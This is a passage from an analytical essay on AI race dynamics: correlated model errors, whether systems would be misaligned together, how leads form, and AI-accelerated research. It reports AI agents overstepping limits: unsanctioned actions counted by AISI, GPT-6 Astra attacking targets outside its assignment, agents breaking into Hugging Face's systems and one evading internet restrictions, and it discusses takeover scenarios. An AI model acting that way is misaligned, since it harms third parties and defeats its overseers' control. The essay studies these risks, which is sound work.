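Much of this agreement may reflect progress over time. Suppose two companies each release a model in 2024, 2025 and 2026. One company is always better at code and the other at mathematics, but each year's models beat all earlier ones at both. The six models' rankings in code and mathematics would have a correlation of 0.83, even though the two companies rank in opposite order in the two subjects every year. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations for this reason. The 0.73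 correlation is good evidence that capabilities rise together, but weaker evidence that this year's leading models are interchangeable.

Epoch offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. This is close to Pachocki's view. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

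In the deep world, a developer can hardly get far ahead in one dangerous ability without getting ahead in general. In the contingent world, developers' systems stay alike only as long as the developers want the same things, so a military laboratory with unusual priorities could build a system that is hard to place on the common scale. Its ECI might even be low, since Epoch says highly specialised models can score badly on the index despite being very capable in their own field.

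Other researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one that year. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so their scores may understate how far these models are behind the leaders.

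### The same mistakes

Two models with the same ECI score may have missed the same questions or completely different ones. To find out which, researchers have compared models' mistakes directly.

If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose at random among the three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

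Kim and colleagues also estimated which pairs of models are most alike. On Helm, having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, and accuracy matters much more. Their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on 74 percent. On the second leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds only 5 points, and having the same developer adds 7. Both datasets suggest that models from different companies make more similar mistakes as they improve, but only the second suggests that the developer still matters much.

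The models in that study are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges, which read two answers and pick the better one. They measured the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. They converted each correlation into the number of independent judges that would give the same information. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). The table gives the results for 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test for judges.

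| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models from Google | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A correlation of 0.56 is high. Two judges that are each wrong 8 percent of the time would both be wrong in only 0.6 percent of cases if their errors were independent. With this correlation, they are both wrong in 4.8 percent, so each judge makes about six in ten of the other's mistakes.

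Among the leading models, sharing a developer made almost no difference to how strongly two models correlated. Pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models had 0.40. Capability level made a much larger difference. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

Good models fail mainly on hard questions, which could explain why they fail together. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors, and the correlation among leading models barely changed. But the questions that are hard for small models may not be the same ones that are hard for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hossain and colleagues also trained three small models on preferences with a common method, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That kind of training alone therefore doesn't seem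 to explain why models fail together, and the cause remains unknown.

Tests in particular fields mostly agree with these results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

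The effect was smaller in medicine. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven systems assessed difficult patient cases, and pairs reached the same verdict 74 percent of the time, compared with the 67 percent expected if their failures were independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes, so choosing a model from a different family doesn't guarantee an independent second opinion.

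### How far to trust these comparisons

Models can agree simply because they favour the same answer position. Two models that both choose option C when unsure will often give the same wrong answer, even if the gaps in their knowledge differ. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces most of the pattern shared across models on 500 questions to such preferences, and little of it remained after the researchers rotated the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for each model's favourite options and still finds more agreement than expected by chance. Of the 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku missed, they gave the same wrong answer to 10, or 67 percent, compared with 31 percent expected by chance. The sample is small, and at least one of the questions may have had the wrong answer listed as correct.

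Marking errors can also inflate the figures for very accurate models, which make few mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer that was marked wrong for 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six answers were right but in a different format from the answer key. On the other four, the models all failed for the same reason, such as following the same convention for reporting a quantity. Agreement between leading models is therefore usually a good sign that an answer is right. When they agree on a wrong answer, asking another model of the same kind probably won't help.

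Forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But if two forecasters each give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, they make the same error even if both reasoned well and independently. This also affects human forecasters, yet their errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

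*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests the opposite. Claude and Gemini performed best across its 62 tasks, but their error patterns were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Most of the weaker models had almost identical patterns, with an average correlation of 0.90. Greater capability therefore doesn't always make models' errors more alike, and whether it does probably depends on what the tasks require.

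Multiple-choice answers also reveal little about how models write. Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The responses were similar in meaning across models, as Jiang and colleagues had also found (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). But this similarity didn't predict which models would fail together on ten benchmarks. On a scale of shared errors where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models whose responses were closest in meaning scored 0.141, and pairs whose responses were furthest apart scored 0.139.

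Tieman and Markou had more success with file compression. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns of wording and order. They removed the effect of how often each character appears and found that the pairs with the most shared patterns scored 0.167 for shared errors, while the pairs with the fewest scored 0.086. These scores look low next to the agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' study, partly because Tieman and Markou's definition of chance already allows for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. Their results suggest that some models are more independent than others, but a reader comparing the meaning of their answers wouldn't notice.

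### Would systems be aligned or misaligned together?

Two AI systems can make the same mistakes about chemistry or law without having the same aims. Since 2020, AI safety researchers have debated homogeneity, the idea that advanced systems are likely to be aligned or misaligned together.

The argument for homogeneity starts from cost. Training an advanced system is very expensive, while running another copy is cheap, so most organisations will use or adapt a system that somebody else has trained. Some will still train their own, such as governments worried about depending on another country, but they can't afford a failed training run, so they will copy a method that has already worked. Developers will also use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which would tend to pass on whatever alignment the first ones had. As costs fall, reckless developers will also be able to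 train advanced systems, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of what they can build.

If this is right, a safe system from one company and a dangerous system from another are unlikely to exist side by side. Getting the first system right would still matter a great deal, because its successors and imitators would inherit its flaws whether or not it gave its owner any power over them. A careful developer could do the most good by finding a safe method before everyone else copied a dangerous one. Homogeneity could also remove an early warning, because systems that were all misaligned in similar ways might all behave well until they could act together.

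Critics replied that a claim of similarity has to specify what the systems share. Developers might use the same algorithms but different data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular uses. If alignment depends on fine-tuning, these systems could pursue quite different things. Defenders answered that fine-tuning for a task mostly specifies which task a general system should do. In their view, whether the system tries to do that task or pursues something else depends on the earlier training that made it general, and they expected developers to carry out that training in much the same way.

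The defenders' answer looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of improvement comes from training after the first stage. Companies can make different choices in this later training. The lasting differences between Claude and OpenAI's models suggest that a developer's priorities can affect what its systems are good at. Those priorities could also affect how the systems behave, although the benchmarks don't measure this.

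Some studies of large neural networks indirectly support the idea that the leading systems are alike. In these studies, separate training runs produced more similar predictions as the networks grew. But the runs used the same kind of data and objective, so the studies don't measure how much difference companies' own choices make.

Critics also questioned whether similar systems would act together. People are built much alike and still fight one another, and even identical systems could conflict if they worked for different owners. Misaligned systems might also have different goals, in which case one could expose another. And if developers learn from failures and correct them, later systems will be better aligned than earlier ones. Systems might still be alike at any given time, but the first one's alignment wouldn't determine the alignment of all the rest.

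### What safety tests can tell us

To find out who is right, researchers would have to run the same safety tests on several companies' models and repeat them with each new generation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared models across companies and across generations, though not in one experiment. In August 2026 it counted 17 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

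In September AISI compared two generations of OpenAI's models. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos 5's count is 8.5 times Sol's, and Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's. The difference between two generations from one developer may therefore be almost as striking as the difference between two developers. But one result is a count of actions and the other is a share of runs, so they can't be combined to rank Astra against Mythos 5.

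The August counts are weak evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI as developers. Comparing them requires the number of attempts, since 17 actions in 170 attempts is the same rate as two in 20. If the models had equal numbers of attempts and every action was a separate event, chance alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 17 to 2. Even then, the true ratio of their rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to about 75. If several of the actions came from a single run that went wrong, the evidence would be even weaker.

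Capability is another possible explanation. A more capable model has more ways to overstep its instructions, and its attempts succeed more often. Comparing two companies' models at different capability levels can therefore make one company look more careful than the other when the models differ only in capability. The same problem affects the September result, because Astra is the newer and stronger model. Astra's rate was also measured without its usual safeguards, so it doesn't estimate how often the released product would do the same thing.

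Results from two generations at each company would be more informative. Suppose one company's rate rises from 6 to 29 percent between generations and its rival's rises from 8 to 27 percent. Capability would then explain most of the danger, as the single-scale picture predicts. If the rival's rate instead stayed at 8 percent while its models became just as capable, that would be good evidence that the developer mattered.

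Even a reliable difference between today's models might disappear before either developer reaches the critical level, which is when the difference would matter. Someone who saw only the August counts might have backed OpenAI as the more careful company. The September result suggests that such a judgment could quickly go out of date, because a developer's next model can behave quite differently from its last.

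### Where each picture fits

A single scale is a good approximation of the leading systems' general capability. Models from the leading developers improve at most things together, and the differences between them are small compared with the progress from one generation to the next. Treating them as separate systems is more useful for particular skills, where a company's priorities still matter.

The evidence on errors also supports a single scale, though less strongly. If leading systems share blind spots, a failure in one company's system is a warning about its rivals' systems too. Shared flaws also weaken the argument for pausing alone, because a second system adds less danger if it has the same flaws as the first. Suppose two systems each have a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 64 percent. With a correlation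 of 0.56, the figure for the three leading judges, the chance falls to 51 percent, and with identical flaws it falls to 40 percent. Nobody knows the correlation for disasters, which may be very different from that for judging answers.

Alignment matters most for deciding whether to view the leading systems as rivals or as levels of one capability scale, but it is also where the evidence is thinnest. The tests so far fit real differences between developers, a common rise in risk as systems become more capable, or both. They don't justify treating any company's next system as the safe one.

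No test of similarity can fully refute the separate-systems picture, because two governments could own identical, perfectly aligned systems and give them opposite instructions. Someone who fears a rival's intentions more than an accident would still care who built advanced AI first.

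## How leads arise, how long they last and how developers act on them

Two developers with similar systems can still reach a given level at different times. Among released models, those differences have been short-lived.

### How often first place changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place had changed 17 times by June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

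These figures count models, so they include cases where a company beat its own record. Epoch AI lists o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro as successive record holders among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Only two of the four changes in that run were between companies, from OpenAI to Google and back. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4's release. The count is undated, but if it runs to autumn 2026, companies have held the record for an average of just under three months since GPT-4 lost it.

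First place can change often even when no lab is ahead in what it can build. Suppose two labs are always equally capable, and each releases its best model every 14 weeks, seven weeks after the other's release. First place then changes every seven weeks, although neither lab ever has a lead in capability.

The scores at the top are also close together. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 61, Claude Fable 5 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of several tests, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which moved the company only to second place on that index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

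Open-weight models are further behind. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be longer if open-weight developers tune their models to the benchmarks.

The two averages, 8 points and four months, don't match the long-run trend. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Gaining 8 points in four months would require a rate of 24 points a year. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a lag in months is measured from the date when the leaders were at the follower's present level. If a leader releases a model 5 points better than any before it, the gap grows by 5 points that day, but the lag in months stays the same at first.

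### What closes a lead

New methods can spread quickly, as reasoning models did. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models, so a company that kept to the old method would have fallen 8 points further behind each year. But Google took the record with a reasoning model after six and a half months. The dates don't show whether Google learned from OpenAI or was already working on the same idea. Even without a published method, rivals could see from OpenAI's product that the approach worked, which would have given them a direction for their own research.

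Researchers who change employers bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed, so a company that has fallen behind can narrow the gap by hiring them. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed, and the company is now among those releasing major models.

Theft would close a gap faster. A trained model is a set of files containing its parameters, and anyone who copied them would immediately have the leader's current level of capability. But the thief would still need chips to run the model, and researchers and more chips to build the next one, so the theft wouldn't speed up the thief's later progress.

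*Distillation* means training a model on a rival's outputs. The follower sends many questions to the rival's product, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the rival's parameters, code or training data. The follower pays mainly for the questions and the training, because the rival has already paid for the experiments that produced a good model.

However, a follower can distil only what a model shows its users, so it can't copy a system that the leader keeps in-house. Distillation also helps less with surpassing a model than with matching it. A developer that relied on distillation would therefore tend to stay behind the leader, and how far behind would depend partly on how long the leader waited before releasing its models.

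In April 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information about attempts to distil their models, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI has also warned the US government about distillation by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Sharing makes sense because a distiller can spread its questions across several companies' products so no single company notices anything unusual.

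The arrangement protects the three companies' leads over outsiders, but not over one another. They share a commercial interest in it because Chinese models are often cheaper to use and have drawn customers such as Airbnb and Pinterest. Epoch's average lag covers months both before and after the companies began cooperating, so it can't show whether cooperation has slowed anyone down.

### How a constant lead becomes a larger gap

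A fixed lead in time can become a growing gap in capability. In Gan's model of a full-speed takeoff, AI crosses the second half of the capability scale in only about the last three of 18 months.

Suppose a second lab follows exactly the same path three months later. Gan's formulas give the following positions, as percentages of the scale.

| Month of the leader's takeoff | Leader | Lab three months behind | Gap |
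|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| 9 | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| 15 | 49% | 29% | 20 points |
| 18 | 100% | 49% | 51 points |

The lead is three months in every row, but the gap grows more than eightfold. When the leader finishes, the other lab is only halfway up, and even a lab one month behind would be three-quarters of the way up.

The lagging lab has also avoided most of the danger so far. In Gan's calibration, three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the scale. If the leader's system caused a disaster in the last three months, the follower would still have been working with systems from the safer first half.

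The table is based on the assumption that the follower is three months behind in both chips and capability. If it started three months late but had as much compute as the leader on every date, it would advance faster than the leader had at the same level. By Gan's formulas, it would finish only about five weeks after the leader, though it would be just 71 percent of the way up when the leader finished.

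On Epoch's scale, the frontier has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, so a lead of a given length in time has equalled the same number of points throughout. At 14 points a year, a three-month lead is 3.5 points whether the leader is at 140 or 160. That lead would become more valuable only if progress accelerated or each point came to matter more. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, for example, a three-month lead would be 7 points.

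In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may wait for its rival so that both can pace, but it won't wait if the gap is too large. If the race accelerates, the same lead in months becomes a larger gap, which could make waiting unattractive.

### Could one project dominate without a sudden jump?

Kokotajlo used similar reasoning in 2019 to argue that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Many people had associated that outcome with a sudden leap, in which one AI system improves itself too quickly for anyone else to respond. They expected that if progress were gradual and spread over many projects, several would remain close enough to keep one another in check.

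Kokotajlo argues that, historically, a technological lead of a few decades could be decisive but a lead of a few months usually wasn't. If AI makes technology advance many times faster, a few months could contain as much progress as decades did before. One project could then get far enough ahead to dominate just by keeping the sort of lead that companies already have, without making a sudden jump.

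The required speed of progress depends on the length of the lead. Technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as before for a three-month lead to equal 20 years of progress at the old pace. If it advanced only twice as fast, the same lead would equal six months. The argument is therefore about a future stage of AI development, and the present size of leads is poor evidence against it.

Christiano and Hanson, who doubt that one project could get so far ahead, can reply that spillover might speed up too. AI systems that help the leader invent things could also help a follower copy those inventions. If progress became twice as fast and the follower's lag shrank from three months to six weeks, the gap in capability would stay the same. Kokotajlo's conclusion holds only if the lag shrinks more slowly than progress speeds up, and nobody knows whether it would.

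To turn a lead in software into military or economic power, the leader would also have to build factories, weapons or something else that it could use against its opponents. Building things takes time even when the designs are excellent, and rivals could use that time to form alliances, steal the technology or cut off the leader's supplies.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects the delay to be short. She thinks that AI systems produced by a feedback loop of AI-driven research could develop new weapons very quickly and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But systems with that ability wouldn't necessarily use it for the project that built them. If the leader's system were misaligned, the leader could lose along with everyone else.

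Kokotajlo now expects such a feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, in 2027. How plausible that is depends partly on whether AI has already begun to speed up AI research.

### Is AI speeding up its developers' research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

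Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of it to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR stressed that the 80 percent figure was very uncertain. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have been advancing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

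AI worked mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR also saw no strong evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress within a year, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that publishing them could amount to "handing out a roadmap", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to tell by how much. The explanation for the redactions is reasonable, but the company with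 the most to gain from a reputation for fast progress still decided what the public could see.

The speed-up is clear only when unreleased models are included. The Haiku 5.5 system card, which Anthropic published with one of its smaller models, had put it at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it is based on newer internal results. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

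METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that it had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which used a new method that people could have found without much help from AI.

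Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment. The central estimate in that assessment is almost exactly at the threshold and the range extends well to either side, so the published figures can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it.

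### What staff say about their own productivity

Claims by employees are much larger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort.

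Even an accurate figure of 12 wouldn't mean that the company advanced 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a claim that Mythos had made staff four times as productive. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic benefits as much from AI as it would if each employee worked four times as fast without it. The article calls this very unlikely.

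The share of code that AI writes is a similarly poor guide. Anthropic says its engineers now use Claude to write more than 90 percent of the code changes they accept (Moise, 2026, *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2*). That figure reflects how the engineers work, but it doesn't measure how much sooner they finish or whether the additional code is useful.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, uses the company's own data to estimate the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

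Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the increase may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. If they learned which tasks agents did well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved.

Agents were also doing far more work. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. A developer without large revenues or its own models would struggle to match this level of use, so the cost of AI assistance could itself keep followers behind.

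OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its computing power. Questions about trade-offs leave less room for exaggeration than questions about productivity, but these trade-offs were hypothetical.

People still supplied most of the important ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that one of his ideas worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

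OpenAI's output doesn't show a large speed-up. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's in-house version of Epoch's index, which is 17 percent faster than Epoch's long-run figure of 14 points a year.

The two companies may differ partly because their indexes measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research.

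Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that agents complete much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks, because real work is messier. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts predicted. His argument uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable details, so it doesn't directly contradict METR.

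Together these findings make some acceleration likely, but they don't show that one company is pulling away. If one lab's progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year while a rival's stayed at 14, the gap between them would grow in about seven months by 8 points, the average gap between open and closed models. If both labs' progress doubled, the gap would also grow, unless the follower's lag in months fell by at least half.

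A developer's lead also depends on who can use its tools. When Anthropic or OpenAI sells a model, customers can use it for their own research, so its release helps many developers at once. The company's own advantage comes from the models it hasn't released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, and its staff used internal models while outsiders worked with older ones. Longer delays between training and release would increase that advantage.

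### What people do when they fall behind

The models differ on what a laggard does. In some of the patent-race models it gives up, while in Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium it races against a leader that would prefer to pause. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in the laggard's position and observed what they did.

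Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and paid more per round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would finish. The average length was nine rounds.

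The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

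Fernández Domingos and Han announced two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

The payoffs may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. A rival who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 percent risk. The rival can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe. Players in every group could therefore expect to gain from a little unsafe behaviour, as long as the other player didn't respond.

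Other players did respond to their opponents' choices. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people, excluding the first round. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8.

Falling behind had a weaker effect than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

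Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, and people who began with Unsafe tended to continue with it, so some players may have been both reckless and ahead. The findings about opponents and position also came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned, so they are only suggestive until another experiment repeats them.

The experiment resembles the separate-systems picture more than the single-scale one, because it has a finish and a winner, and each player's choices endanger only that player. It can't show whether people would be more careful if a rival's recklessness could destroy them too. The volunteers also weren't running companies, with boards, regulators and reputations to consider. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation, and little to the idea that a laggard drops out.

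### The pauses of July to September 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, while it improved its security and monitoring. The pause lasted two weeks and covered models it planned to deploy. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations' systems during tests, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

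OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in a training run evaded restrictions on its internet access. It also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Their rivals went on releasing models during these months, and so did OpenAI and Anthropic.

| 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Other developers |
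|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | |
| August | No flagship release; some training paused | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6, an experimental version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI paused training again | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash; Gemini 4 Argon announced |

The release dates in the August row can't show whether rivals took advantage of the pauses. Developers spend months preparing a model, so those companies had probably planned their August releases before they knew about any pause. To show that they sped up in response, one would need to know what they would have done without the pauses, or at least how their internal training changed.

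The pauses were also too small to show up in the rankings. OpenAI's other work continued, but even if all its progress had stopped for two weeks, it would have lost about half a point on Epoch's index at the usual rate of improvement. The margin of error on one model's score can be much larger. Epoch's 90 percent interval for o1, for example, spans almost 3 points.

The pauses also did not stop either company from advancing. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks in a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports that Astra took about half as long per task. Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, another between August and September, and a third between September and October. We can therefore learn little from the pauses about what would happen if a leader stopped advancing while its rivals continued.

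OpenAI's researchers spent 77 percent more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, and the growth picked up after the scare of the Hugging Face incident. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who moved from other projects. The pause may or may not have contributed to the increase.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the agreement between competing labs as rare, but pointed to other forces still pushing for faster development.

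Releases have continued since then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nine days later, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon at about the same time. Some were small advances. Artificial Analysis described Neon as a slight improvement on its predecessor at a lower cost. Mythos 5.2 found 10.2 percent more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on one internal test but scored about the same on Anthropic's other tests of that ability, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

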